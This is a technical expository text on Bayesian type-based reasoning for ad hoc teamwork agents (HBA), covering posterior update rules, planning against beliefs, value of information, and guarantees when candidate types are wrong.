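The foraging tests covered both situations, each with 1,000 games on an 8×8 grid with two players and five items. In the first, the partner switched among the four hand-written foragers every 10 to 20 steps, and all four were on HBA's list. In the second, the partner kept one type but could see only three, five or seven squares, while the types on HBA's list could see the whole grid. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared the time-weighted sum with a product over the whole history and a product over the last nine actions. The sum was significantly more efficient than either product in both tests. In the first, it also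 matched an HBA agent that always knew the partner's current type. Every version collected all the items in every game.

The short product had almost the same memory as the sum, so forgetting alone can't explain why the sum did better. After a switch, a window of nine actions contains moves from both the old type and the new one, and in a product a single move that contradicts a candidate eliminates it. Candidates with a small slip probability would be less affected, and the tests don't show whether the sum would still beat a short product with such candidates.

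A drawback of forgetting is that a belief based on the last ten actions never settles if the type is redrawn at random every round. With the foraging weights and an even mix of always-A and always-B, the belief keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Theorem 2 covers only the plain sum and a distribution that stays fixed throughout the game, so it does not apply to the first foraging test, where the distribution changed.

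### Types that depend on one another

Like the product posterior, the sum posterior assumes that the players' types are independent. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show how this can fail, using an example with two players who are each always-A or always-B but never have the same type. The types are (A, B) in half the rounds and (B, A) in the other half, so each player individually is always-A half the time. HBA therefore gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, although (A, A) and (B, B) never occur, and predicts that the players will choose the same action in half the rounds.

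Suppose A means walking to a heavy item that the robot can load only with help from both of the others. The robot will estimate a one in four chance that both will come, when the true chance is zero.

The *correlated posterior* keeps one score for each combination of types, θ_{−i}:

Pr(θ_{−i} | H^t) ∝ P(θ_{−i}) Σ_{τ=0}^{t−1} Π_{j≠i} π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ_j).

The correlated posterior multiplies the probabilities of the players' actions within each round, then adds these products across rounds. If two players have types (A, B) in one round and (B, A) in the next, those two combinations each score 1 and the other two score 0. Theorem 3 states that this posterior converges to the true type distribution, whether or not the types are correlated, if overlap and stochasticity go to zero. The proof is the same as for Theorem 2, so it also needs a uniform prior.

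The number of scores in the correlated posterior grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten candidates for each of four other players, the sum posterior needs 40 scores and the correlated posterior needs 10,000. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the agent can run each candidate once per step and reuse its output in every combination, so it still runs only 40 programmes. However, it must store and update all 10,000 scores.

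None of this is necessary if each player keeps one type for the whole game. For example, a designer who knows that a team has exactly one goalkeeper can give zero prior probability to every combination of types that doesn't have exactly one, and use the ordinary product over combinations.

### Estimating the weights directly

Statisticians have a standard treatment for data that come from several sources in unknown proportions, called a *mixture model*. If the type changes independently in every round, and type θ comes up with an unknown probability w(θ), then the probability of the partner's actions is

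Π_τ Σ_θ w(θ) · π_j(H^τ, a_j^τ, θ).

The agent either starts with a prior over the possible weights and updates it with this likelihood, or chooses the weights that maximise the likelihood. For A, A, B, A, the maximum is at w_1 = 0.625, the same answer as the corrected sum.

The table compares the rules for the types that play A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, with equal priors.

| Rule | Weight of type 1 after A, A, B, A | Limit if type 1 is always true | Limit if each is true half the time |
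|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Mixture weights | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |

The product goes to 0 in the last column because a partner that plays A 70 per cent of the time resembles type 2 slightly more than type 1. The sum does better there, giving A a probability of 0.73, close to the true 0.70. Only the mixture model is right in both columns. It doesn't require low overlap or deterministic types, but the types must be distinguishable. The prior's influence also fades as evidence accumulates, provided the prior allows all possible weights.

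The mixture model takes more computation because the exact distribution over the weights generally has no simple form. The agent has to approximate it or repeat an optimisation as the history grows. In the case covered by Theorem 2, however, every action reveals the type that produced it, so the agent only has to count. The repaired sum with c imaginary rounds is then the exact Bayesian answer under a Dirichlet prior, the usual prior for such counts. The sum posterior is best understood as a substitute for the mixture model that takes less computation and is accurate when the candidates rarely agree.

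### Tracking a type that persists for a while

In a mixed distribution, the partner's current type does not affect its next one. Most real partners are steadier, and the usual model for them is a *hidden Markov model*. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty (2026)*, which predicts what drivers will do next, lists the three parts of a hidden Markov model: a starting distribution, a matrix of probabilities for moving from one hidden intention to another, and a model of what an observer sees under each intention. For HBA, the hidden intention would be the partner's current type, and the candidate types would supply the model of what an observer sees.

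*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference (2026)* gives a simple matrix for a partner with K = 4 types. The type stays the same with probability 1 − p and changes to each of the others with probability p / (K − 1), where p is 0.05 by default. A type therefore lasts 20 steps on average. The agent updates its belief b in two stages:

b⁻(θ) = (1 − p) · b(θ) + p/(K − 1) · (1 − b(θ))

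b_new(θ) ∝ π_j(H^t, a_j^t, θ) · b⁻(θ).

The first line allows for a switch, and the second is the ordinary product update. If p is zero, the result is the product posterior. If p is positive, no type's probability can stay at zero, because the first line adds a little back at every step.

The joiner and the loner from the earlier example step towards the large item with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the partner takes 20 steps towards the item and then starts walking away, the product and the plain sum both take 20 steps in the new direction to return to even odds, while the time-weighted sum takes about five. With p at 0.05, the filter's belief in a joiner falls from 0.99 to 0.65 after one step away and to 0.16 after two. This fast response also causes false alarms, because a real joiner steps away one time in ten. With a smaller p, the belief falls less after such a step, but the filter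 responds more slowly to a real change.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, use an almost identical rule called *fixed share*. After each product-style update, the agent keeps a fraction 1 − α of every weight and divides the remaining α equally among all types. Their agent, TALENTS, learns its types by grouping recorded play into clusters, and responds to the most probable cluster. They tested the rule in a version of Overcooked by replacing the partner halfway through the game. With α set to zero, the agent couldn't shift its belief to the new partner, and it earned less in the second half. TALENTS also outscored two other agents in a study with 119 people, but that study compared whole agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fixed share.

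Fixed share comes with a guarantee that does not require the true type to be on the list. Over T steps, its total prediction loss exceeds that of the best sequence of N candidates with m − 1 switches by at most an amount of order

√(T · (m ln N + m ln(T/m))).

The excess loss per step therefore approaches zero if switches are rare enough. Li and colleagues conclude that with a new kind of partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. But the loss in the formula measures prediction error, so a limit on lost payoff would need a further argument.

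Other systems try to detect the change directly. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, ConvCPD turns the likelihoods of the types over time into an image and uses a neural network to detect a switch in it. Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, compared such detectors on two simulated robot arms that share a workspace. One arm changed its behaviour once per episode, for example from helping to blocking. Detection cut the average number of collisions after the change from 2.34 to 1.11. Every method detected the change within five steps, but detection rates within three steps ranged from 86 per cent for the best neural networks to 30 per cent for a Bayesian type model with 100 sampled hypotheses, with a classical Bayesian change detector at 58 per cent. The networks had been trained on the same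 kinds of switch used in the test. Collisions were similar for all the detectors, so the differences in speed had little effect on safety.

### A language-model agent that tracks its partner's current skill

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its agent plays a burrito-making version of Overcooked. A large language model chooses the agent's next skill, such as boiling rice or washing plates, and a simple controller carries it out over many steps. The partner works the same way, and the agent sees the partner's movements but not which skill the partner is carrying out.

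The agent's belief about this skill is a product over a short window, which starts when the partner last completed a skill and covers at most ten steps. At each completion, the agent resets its belief to a prior based on counts:

b(ψ) = (C(ψ) + 1) / Σ_ψ' (C(ψ') + 1),

where C(ψ) is the number of times the partner seems to have completed skill ψ. With six skills, a partner that has washed plates four times and done nothing else starts the next window with a probability of 0.5 for washing and 0.1 for each other skill. The rule thus treats the skill as fixed within a window and estimates mixture weights across windows. The agent doesn't know the partner's controller, so it uses its own to calculate how likely each movement would be under each skill.

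Before each update, the agent also checks how well the most probable skill explains the partner's recent movements. If the joint probability of those movements under that skill is below 0.04, the agent may abandon its own skill and ask the language model for a new one. It does so only if its estimate of the partner's skill has been stable for three updates, its belief in that estimate is at least 0.65, and it hasn't interrupted itself in the last six steps. The fixed threshold is a weakness because the joint probability falls as the window fills. Ten movements with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of about 0.03, which is below the threshold.

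Goel and colleagues tested the agent on three kitchen layouts with 12 trained partners, each of which preferred certain tasks. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't interrupt a skill when its partner changes course. The figures are averages over all partners. The last two columns give the share of decisions in which the agent correctly identified the partner's skill but still chose or continued a skill that didn't complement it.

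| Layout | Correct skill estimates, Bayesian agent | Correct skill estimates, ProAgent | Unsuitable choice, Bayesian agent | Unsuitable choice, ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Ring | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The Bayesian agent was hardly better at recognising skills, so its advantage came from acting on what it recognised. In the open kitchen, with GPT-4o as the planner, it scored 1,533 with one group of partners, compared with ProAgent's 732. With another group there, it did slightly worse than ProAgent (337 against 388). TALENTS, which had trained in this game, beat the Bayesian agent with every group in the other two layouts.

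Interrupting at the right moment also avoided a lot of planning. With the first group in the open kitchen, the agent interrupted itself about twice per game. A version that replanned every ten steps interrupted itself 43 times and scored 1,490. Another version, which used a second language model to decide when to replan, interrupted itself 119 times and scored 1,480. When Goel and colleagues switched off the interruptions but still gave the planner the belief, the score fell to 1,190. Across seven settings, the interruptions clearly reduced unsuitable choices in five but clearly raised the score in only two.

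The study supports using a belief to decide when to replan. It provides less evidence about how to compute that belief, because it doesn't compare its method with a plain product, a sum or a filter with a fixed switching probability. The partners also kept the same overall policies throughout each game. In HBA's terms, each partner was a single type that moved from task to task, so a designer who could have specified that type would not have needed an update rule that allows for switches.

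## Choosing an action against the belief

Once HBA has a belief, it needs the expected long-term payoff of every available action. Two equations define this payoff, and each one refers to the other:

E(Ĥ, a_i) = Σ_{θ_{−i}} Pr(θ_{−i} | Ĥ) Σ_{a_{−i}} Q(Ĥ, (a_i, a_{−i})) · Π_{j≠i} π_j(Ĥ, a_j, θ_j)

Q(Ĥ, a) = Σ_{s'} T(s, a, s') · [ u_i(s, a) + γ max_{a'_i} E(⟨Ĥ, a, s'⟩, a'_i) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

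- Ĥ is a history that the agent imagines, and s is the last state in it. The calculation starts from the real history, H^t.
- E(Ĥ, a_i) is the expected payoff of the agent's own action a_i after that history.
- θ_{−i} is a combination of hypothesised types, one for each of the other players, and Pr(θ_{−i} | Ĥ) is the belief in that combination.
- a_{−i} is a combination of actions by the other players. The product of the π_j terms is the probability that players of those types choose it.
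- Q(Ĥ, a) is the value of the joint action a. It consists of the immediate payoff u_i(s, a) and the discounted value of what follows.
- ⟨Ĥ, a, s'⟩ is the imagined history with the joint action a and the next state s' added to the end.

The equation for E is Harsanyi's equilibrium condition for the ad hoc agent alone, with the belief replacing Δ and Q replacing the immediate payoff. The equation for Q is Bellman's, and its "max" means that the agent expects to choose as well as it can at every later step. The equations have no "max" for the other players, who do what their types predict.

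### Learning inside the plan

Albrecht and colleagues published the equations in this form in 2016. In the 2013 and 2014 versions, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used Pr(θ_{−i} | H^t) instead of Pr(θ_{−i} | Ĥ). The earlier planner therefore keeps its current belief fixed throughout the look-ahead, while the later one updates the belief along each imagined history.

A game of three rounds shows the difference. The partner has a favourite action, left or right, and the agent considers both equally likely.

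1. In round 1, the agent can probe, which costs 0.2, or wait, which costs nothing.
2. In round 2, the partner plays its favourite if the agent probed. Otherwise it makes a neutral move that reveals nothing.
3. In round 3, the agent can bet on left or right. The bet pays +1 if it names the favourite and −1 if it doesn't. Declining to bet pays 0.

When the updating planner simulates probing and then seeing the partner play left, its belief in "left" rises to 1 on that branch, so a bet on left is worth 1. The same holds for right, so probing is worth −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, and waiting is worth 0.

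The fixed-belief planner simulates the same branch but still assigns left and right a probability of one half each in round 3. It therefore calculates that a bet is worth nothing, values probing at −0.2, and waits. It would update its real belief if the partner revealed anything, but it never probes, so the partner has no reason to.

Decision theorists call the gain from being able to act on an answer the *value of information*. Here it is 1, the difference between a certain win and a bet with an expected value of 0. If the agent already believes with probability b > 1/2 that left is the favourite, an uninformed bet is worth 2b − 1 and the information is worth 2(1 − b). Probing is worthwhile as long as b is below 0.9. For the fixed-belief planner, probing is 0.2 worse than waiting, whatever b is.

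Keeping the belief fixed amounts to assuming that the partner's type is redrawn at random before every round, with probabilities given by the current belief. If that were true and the agent knew the probabilities, the fixed-belief formula would be exact, because the type in one round would give no information about the type in the next. The assumption is wrong for a partner that keeps one type. Because the candidate programmes receive the imagined history as input, the fixed-belief planner still accounts for the partner's reactions, such as retaliation by tit-for-tat, but it leaves out how the agent's own belief would change as it learns.

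*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) shows that if the types react only to the current state, the updating formula is the exact solution of a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the other players' types. The visible state and the belief then fully describe the agent's situation at any moment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that once the belief is part of the state, the Bellman equation already includes the value of information, so the designer need not add a bonus for exploring.

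Zhu and Lin also describe a planner that makes the opposite mistake to the fixed-belief one. *QMDP* works out the best plan against each type separately and then averages the values of each action, weighted by the belief. This amounts to assuming that the agent will know the type for certain from the next round on, whatever it does now. In the three-round game, QMDP expects to win the bet without paying for the probe:

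| Planner | Value it gives to waiting | Value it gives to probing | Choice | Actual expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating belief | 0 | 0.8 | Probe | 0.8 |
| Fixed belief | 0 | −0.2 | Wait | 0 |
| QMDP | 1 | 0.8 | Wait | 0 |

### Is HBA optimal?

In 2013, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy stated that HBA would be *optimally efficient* if each player keeps one type, the true types are on the list, and every true type is a *deterministic learner*, meaning that it always learns the same thing from the same history. They assumed at the time that HBA would come to know the types. Its expected payoffs would then be correct, so maximising them would be optimal.

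A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma puts this to the test. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game has no last round, and γ is 0.9. The partner is one of the two types from the earlier example: an unconditional cooperator or a trigger agent, here called the punisher, which never forgives a defection. Both types meet the conditions. The agent's discounted totals are:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Punisher |
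|---|---|---|
| Agent always cooperates | 3 / 0.1 = 30 | 30 |
| Agent always defects | 5 / 0.1 = 50 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 14 |

If p is the probability the agent gives to the partner being the punisher, defecting is worth 50 − 36p. This is less than the 30 from cooperating whenever p is above 5/9. The agent then cooperates, and so does the partner, whichever type it is. Because both types act the same way, the agent's belief doesn't change, and it makes the same choice in every later round. If the partner is in fact the unconditional cooperator, the agent earns 3 a round forever instead of the 5 it could have earned by defecting.

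The claim fails at its first step because the agent predicts every move correctly without ever learning the type. Updating the belief during planning makes no difference in this game. A defection would reveal the type, but the agent's best move afterwards is to defect against either type, so the information could not change any later decision.

Below 5/9 the agent defects immediately, as it would with a uniform prior. If the partner is the punisher, the agent knows this by the second round and earns 14 in total instead of 30. The claim could still hold here if it applied only once the agent knows the type, since defecting is the best reply after the punishment has begun. But that reading doesn't cover the agent that keeps cooperating, because that agent never learns the type.

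More patience doesn't solve the problem either. For a discount factor γ, the threshold is p = 1/(2γ), which falls towards one half as γ approaches 1. A more patient agent is slightly less willing to risk a defection, because it loses more from a permanent punishment.

Exploration becomes attractive if the punishment can end, as it can when tit-for-tat replaces the punisher. Suppose the agent believes with probability q that its partner plays tit-for-tat. It can defect once, then cooperate in the next round while watching whether the partner retaliates. If the partner does, both go back to cooperating, and the agent's total is 29.3 instead of 30. If not, the agent defects from then on, for a total of 48.2. The test loses 0.7 in the first case and gains 18.2 in the second, so it is worthwhile unless q is above 0.96. A fixed-belief planner stops defecting when q is above 0.74, because it doesn't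 take into account that it could adjust its play after seeing the partner's reply. Between these two values, only the updating planner tests its partner.

HBA is therefore optimal in a narrower sense than the 2013 claim suggests. If it plans exactly and updates its belief, it gets the highest possible average payoff over partners drawn from its prior. In the game above, if 60 per cent of partners really are punishers, cooperating averages 30 and defecting averages 28.4, so no agent that starts with only this information can average more than 30. But an agent that is optimal on average can still do badly against the partner it meets. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs (2024)* measures how much an agent loses compared with a best response that knows the true types. In the same game, an agent loses 20 by cooperating with the unconditional cooperator and 16 by defecting against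 the punisher.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that a poor prior or unlucky early observations can leave their Bayesian agent with a policy that is not optimal for the true game. They accept this risk to avoid drastic penalties while learning. That seems right, because an agent that had to identify every partner's type would have to provoke every partner that punishes.

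### The cost of looking ahead

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe the two equations as an infinite regress, because each step of the look-ahead calls for another. If γ is below 1, distant payoffs contribute little and the planner can stop looking ahead at some point, but that may still be many rounds away. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the rounds after the first ten can be worth up to 17 of a possible 50 points. The planner must look 44 rounds ahead to bring the value of the remaining rounds below half a point. With four joint actions per round, a full search would cover about 3 × 10^26 sequences.

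Zhu and Lin put the work of a full search to depth d at

(|A_i| · Π_{j≠i} |Θ_j| · Π_{j≠i} |A_j|)^d,

where |Θ_j| is the number of candidate types for player j. With two players, five actions each and 30 candidates, this comes to 750 branches per step, or about 420 million for three steps. Much of this is avoidable. Q does not depend on the types, so the planner can first average the candidates' predictions into one probability for each action and then branch only on the joint actions, which brings the total back to the 15,625 sequences counted earlier. The number of candidates still adds to the work at each point in the tree, but it no longer multiplies the number of points. The numbers of players and actions have no such remedy, and random changes of state multiply the branches further.

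### A limited horizon

The simplest remedy is to stop after a fixed number of steps and count all later payoffs as zero. This can remove the reason for exploring. If the updating planner looks only two rounds ahead in the three-round game, its calculation includes the loss from the probe but not the payoff from the bet, so it waits.

Zhu and Lin propose a compromise with three stages. The planner updates its belief for the first n steps of the look-ahead, keeps the belief fixed for the next m, and then uses a rough estimate of the value of the state it has reached. In the three-round game, n = 2 is enough, because the partner has revealed its favourite by then. Updating takes little time compared with the search, so they suggest updating throughout the look-ahead unless it is unusually slow. Keeping the belief fixed is more useful for the distant future, where an ordinary single-agent solver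 can handle repeated states efficiently.

For their matches against people, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy looked up to ten rounds ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one round ahead in rock-paper-scissors. Each match lasted 20 rounds, and the horizon shrank near the end. The planner listed every sequence ω of joint actions that begins with a_i and computed

E(a_i) = Σ_ω [ Π_τ P(a_{−i}^τ) · Σ_τ u_i(a^τ) ],

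where P is the predicted probability of the other player's action, averaged over the types.

Unlike HBA's definition, this adds up the values of the agent's own later actions instead of taking the highest. Every first move has the same number of continuations, so the result ranks the moves as if the agent would choose at random from the next round on. In the three-round game, the possible bets yield +1, −1 and 0 once the favourite is known. These average to 0, so such a planner would not probe even if it updated its belief.

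The formula also changes play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With ten rounds left and no discounting, a planner that takes the maximum cooperates with the cooperator-or-punisher partner if p is above 0.5, while the summing planner cooperates if p is above about 0.29. The summing planner expects to defect in half of the later rounds anyway, so defecting now adds only 2 points against an unconditional cooperator. This may have made HBA more cooperative with people than its definition implies, although the list of types it used did not include the punisher. The two formulas agree when the horizon is one round, as in rock-paper-scissors.

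### Sampled trajectories and a table of values

Foraging needs a longer horizon than a full search allows, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used sampling there. Their agent keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each state and joint action, all zero at the start. It also keeps an *eligibility trace* e(s, a), which records how recently the game passed through each entry. At every real step, the agent does the following:

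1. For each of its own actions, it averages the table's values over the other players' predicted actions, and takes the action with the highest average.
2. It observes the joint action, its payoff u and the next state s', and updates the table.
3. It imagines x trajectories of up to d steps each, starting from s'. In each imagined step, it usually takes its best action but chooses at random one time in five. The types and the belief supply the other players' actions, and the simulator returns the payoff and the next state.
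4. It updates the table after each imagined step, just as after a real one.

Each update starts with the gap between the value in the table and what the agent has just seen:

δ = β · [ u + γ max_{a'_i} E(s', a'_i) − Q(s, a) ],

where E is the same average over predicted actions as in step 1. The agent sets e(s, a) to 1, adds δ · e to every entry whose trace is at least 0.01, and then multiplies those traces by λ. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set β to 0.2 and both γ and λ to 0.9.

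Suppose the robot loads the large item for the first time and gains 3. The table holds only zeros, so δ is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Whether this success is real or imagined, the entry for loading the item rises by 0.6, the entry for the step before it by 0.54, and the one before that by 0.486.

In the two-player games, the agent sampled x = 3 paths of up to d = 20 steps, so it simulated at most 60 steps for each real one. In the three-player games, it simulated up to 300. This takes far less computation than a full search only three steps deep, and it looks much further ahead. But it is less accurate, because a good plan that appears in none of the samples has no effect on the table.

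The table also doesn't index its values by belief. It stores values for joint actions, so when the belief changes, the agent can immediately reweight them to choose its next move. But the part of each value that concerns later steps still reflects the beliefs the agent held when it learned that value. And because a state has the same values however much the agent knows about its partner, the table can't represent the benefit of reaching that state better informed. The agent makes random exploratory moves only in the imagined steps, not in the real game.

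### Tree search

*UCT* is a search method that builds its look-ahead tree one simulated game, or *rollout*, at a time. At each point in the tree, it favours actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, so most rollouts explore promising lines of play. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes how Barrett and colleagues adapted UCT to type-based planning in 2011 by having each rollout sample a type for every other agent from the current belief.

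Whether the search accounts for the value of a probe depends on how long the planner keeps each sampled type. Suppose it keeps the type for the whole rollout and gives every history its own node in the tree. In the three-round game, only rollouts with a left-favouring partner then reach the history "the agent probed and the partner played left". Betting on left there averages +1, so the search includes the probe's value without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. If the planner instead draws a new type at every step, the bet averages 0 and the search reproduces the fixed-belief formula. Merging all histories that end in the same visible state can also lose the information gained from the probe.

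Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners on a routing problem in which each agent crosses a grid to its own goal without hitting the others. The controlled agent doesn't know the other agents' goals, so it treats every empty cell as a possible goal and each possible goal as a type. The versions of the problem range from two agents and 930 states to 50 agents, 818 types for each of the other agents, and about 10^145 states.

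As the grid grew, planners that solved the whole problem for a given belief became infeasible first, then full-width tree search. Sampled tree search still ran with 50 agents. Random rollouts would rarely have reached a goal in a game that large, so Zhu and Lin estimated the value of a position from collision-free paths that a fast solver computed for all the agents together. Following those paths without search was never the best option, but searching ahead from them improved the results.

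A much simpler planner also did well in most of the tests. It rules out every move that could lead to a collision, then takes the shortest remaining route. An improved version goes around agents that have stopped moving. These planners look one step ahead and hardly use a belief. They work well for routing because a collision counts as the worst possible result and an agent can usually avoid one by waiting. On the foraging grid, the same caution would keep the robot at its small item. Still, the comparison suggests testing a simple rule before building an elaborate planner.

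### Exploring on purpose

Albrecht and colleagues argue that HBA needs no separate method of exploration, because E already includes the benefit of what an action may reveal. This is true of the updating formula if the horizon is long enough and the list contains the true types. They accept that explicit exploration may still help if the horizon is short or if some candidates learn during play.

The most common method is to choose at random now and then. Albrecht and Stone, citing Carmel and Markovitch (1999), point out that this ignores how the random action affects the other agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with the punisher earns 30 points. If it instead chooses at random in one round out of ten, it defects by accident once in 20 rounds on average. The first accidental defection ends cooperation for good, which lowers the agent's expected total to about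 24.

In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found that exploration could considerably improve an agent that learns models of its rivals in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) replaced the agent's single model with a probability distribution over several. Their planner judges each action by its long-term contribution to both the payoff and knowledge of the opponent, and it did better than other ways of exploring. HBA's updating formula follows the same principle. Their 1999 work describes opponents as deterministic finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed number of internal states, whereas HBA accepts any programme as a type.

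Chalkiadakis and Boutilier applied the principle to an agent that doesn't know the payoffs or the transition probabilities either. Its belief covers these as well as the other players' strategies, so exact planning is even less practical. They tried two approximations.

*One-step look-ahead* values each belief the agent might hold after its next action as if the agent would learn nothing more. It therefore counts the value of information that arrives immediately, but would miss the value of the probe in the three-round game, where the information arrives a round later.

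The other approximation adds a bonus to each action for what the agent would gain, on average, by learning that action's true value. Suppose action A is worth 3, while B is worth either 5 or 0 with equal probability, so B's average is 2.5. The agent would gain 2 by switching from A to B if it learned that B is worth 5, and nothing if it learned that B is worth 0. The average gain is 1, which raises B's score to 3.5, so the agent tries B. The bonus is quick to compute but generally too large, since trying an action once rarely reveals its exact value.

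They tested both in a *penalty game*, where two players each choose from three actions and receive the same payoff. Two joint actions yield 10 on average, and a safe one yields 2. If the players aim for different good joint actions, they each lose 20. Every other combination yields nothing. Both players used the same algorithm, and each algorithm was run 30 times. Three rival methods steered their exploration towards the best outcome regardless of penalties. They reached it in nearly every run, but incurred so many penalties along the way that they collected less discounted payoff than the Bayesian agents. With γ at 0.95, the agents with the bonus settled on a joint action worth 10 in 25 runs, and those with one-step look-ahead did so in 14.

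WoLF-PHC, a learner that adjusts its own strategy gradually and keeps no model of the other player, also did better than the three steered methods. With γ at 0.75, it beat the agents with the bonus too. The Bayesian agents in these tests predicted their partner's actions from the frequencies of its past actions, not from a list of types, so the results support weighing information against the reward lost in gathering it more than they support HBA itself.

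When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raised the penalty to 100 and gave the Bayesian agents accurate information about the range of possible payoffs, they settled for the safe payoff of 2 in 22 of 30 runs with one-step look-ahead and in 23 with the bonus. The agents still earned more than the rival methods. Like the agent that keeps cooperating with a possible punisher, they gave up the best outcome because they expected to lose too much while looking for it.

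## Detecting and surviving wrong candidate behaviours

HBA plans using the predictions of its candidate behaviours, so a bad set of candidates leads to bad choices. Its belief doesn't show that the set is bad, because Bayes' rule makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1 even when they all fit the observed actions badly.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give an example in which the partner alternates between left (L) and right (R), starting with L. HBA's list has two candidates, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts only about half of the partner's moves. After the partner's first L, HBA rules out the first candidate and gives the second a probability of 1, although it is wrong too. The second candidate predicts wrongly in round three, and the belief is then undefined.

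A slip probability of 1 per cent prevents the breakdown, but the agent can still be falsely confident. With equal priors, its belief in the second candidate is 0.5 in half of all rounds and 0.99 in the other half, even though that candidate is right only half the time.

### When a wrong list traps the agent

Suppose the agent completes its task as soon as it plays the same action as its partner in the same round. Even with the two wrong candidates, it succeeds by round two, because both correctly predict that the partner will play R in that round.

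The agent now has a single candidate that plays R, L, R, L, with a slip probability of 1 per cent. The agent and its partner play opposite actions in every round. After 20 rounds, the candidate's likelihood is about 10⁻⁴⁰, which is strong evidence against it. But the division in Bayes' rule cancels this likelihood, so the agent's belief in the candidate is still 1.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave the slip out of their version. Without it, the first move would reduce the only candidate's likelihood to zero, and an agent that then chose at random would match its partner within two rounds on average. The slip keeps this wrong candidate in place, though it also protects a correct candidate from being ruled out by an unlucky move.

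They call a list of hypothesised types *critical* if the game has a set of unfinished states with these properties:

- In each of the states, some action could lead to completion, both by HBA's estimate and in fact.
- HBA may get into the set from the start of the game.
- Once in the set, HBA never leaves it.

The task therefore remains possible throughout, and HBA always predicts that it will complete it. Albrecht and Stone's foraging robots got stuck in a similar way, repeating useless actions forever when they had the wrong parameters.

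### Comparing HBA with an agent that knows the types

To find out how much error HBA can tolerate, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare two versions of the same game. In the *ideal process*, HBA always has access to every player's current and future types. In the *actual process*, it has only its list of candidate types and its belief about them. The agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected payoff is the probability of completing the task. With discounting, finishing sooner also increases the payoff.

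Four theorems state when the actual process does as well as the ideal one:

| Theorem | Guarantee | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | If the ideal process has any chance of completing the task, so does the actual one | The list is not critical, and every action HBA picks has a positive expected payoff in the ideal process |
| 5 | If the ideal process is certain to complete the task, so is the actual one | The list is not critical, and HBA moves only to states that the ideal process might also enter |
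| 6 | If the ideal process completes the task with at least some probability, so does the actual one | The list is not critical, and HBA picks only actions that the ideal process might pick |
| 7 | The same holds within any given number of steps | A probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two processes |

Theorem 6 holds in full only without discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a 90 per cent chance of finishing now is worth as much as finishing one step later for certain, so the ideal process may choose either. The theorem then guarantees only that both processes' chances of success lie between the lowest and highest that such choices allow.

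The agent with the R, L, R, L candidate shows why the first three theorems exclude critical lists. After each mismatch, it could still match its partner in the next round, so every action it picks has a positive expected payoff in the ideal process. It meets the other condition of Theorem 4 but never finishes.

The conditions of Theorems 5 and 6 are sufficient but not necessary. With the original two candidates, equal priors and some discounting, HBA rates both actions equally in round one. It matches its partner in that round half the time and otherwise in round two, while the ideal agent always matches in round one. HBA therefore sometimes picks an action that the ideal agent never would, which violates the conditions, but it is still certain to complete the task. Only the guarantee about time fails, because HBA finishes within one round with probability 1/2 instead of 1.

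### What bisimulation adds

A *probabilistic bisimulation* sorts the states of the game into groups. Finished states share a group only with other finished states. Whenever the two processes are in the same group, they must have the same probability of moving to each group next. The total probability of all paths that reach the finished group within t steps is therefore the same for both processes, which proves Theorem 7. The proof works in both directions, so HBA does neither worse nor better than the ideal agent.

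The two agents need not take the same actions. If the paths to the left and right of an obstacle are equally long, the ideal robot may go left while the actual one goes right. Matching positions on the two paths then belong to the same group.

### What a designer can check before play

A model checker, a program that automatically verifies properties of a system, can look for a bisimulation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy consider this the main practical use of Theorem 7, because efficient algorithms for it exist. The guarantee in the table requires only a simulation, a one-way version of the relation, but checking for a simulation takes much more computation.

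Standard algorithms assume that the next state depends only on the current one. The partner's actions may depend on the whole history, and HBA's actions depend on its belief, so the checker's states have to include both the history and the belief. Since the belief can change after every move, even a small game can give the checker a very large number of states.

The check also needs the true types, which an ad hoc agent doesn't have. A designer can still run it with plausible behaviours that are missing from the list, to find out which of them would keep the agent from completing the task. Even then, the result covers only whether the task is completed. If a foraging robot stands by while its partner collects every item, it has completed the task without earning anything. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no task to complete, so the theorems don't help there. Albrecht and colleagues leave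 an analysis of payoffs to future work.

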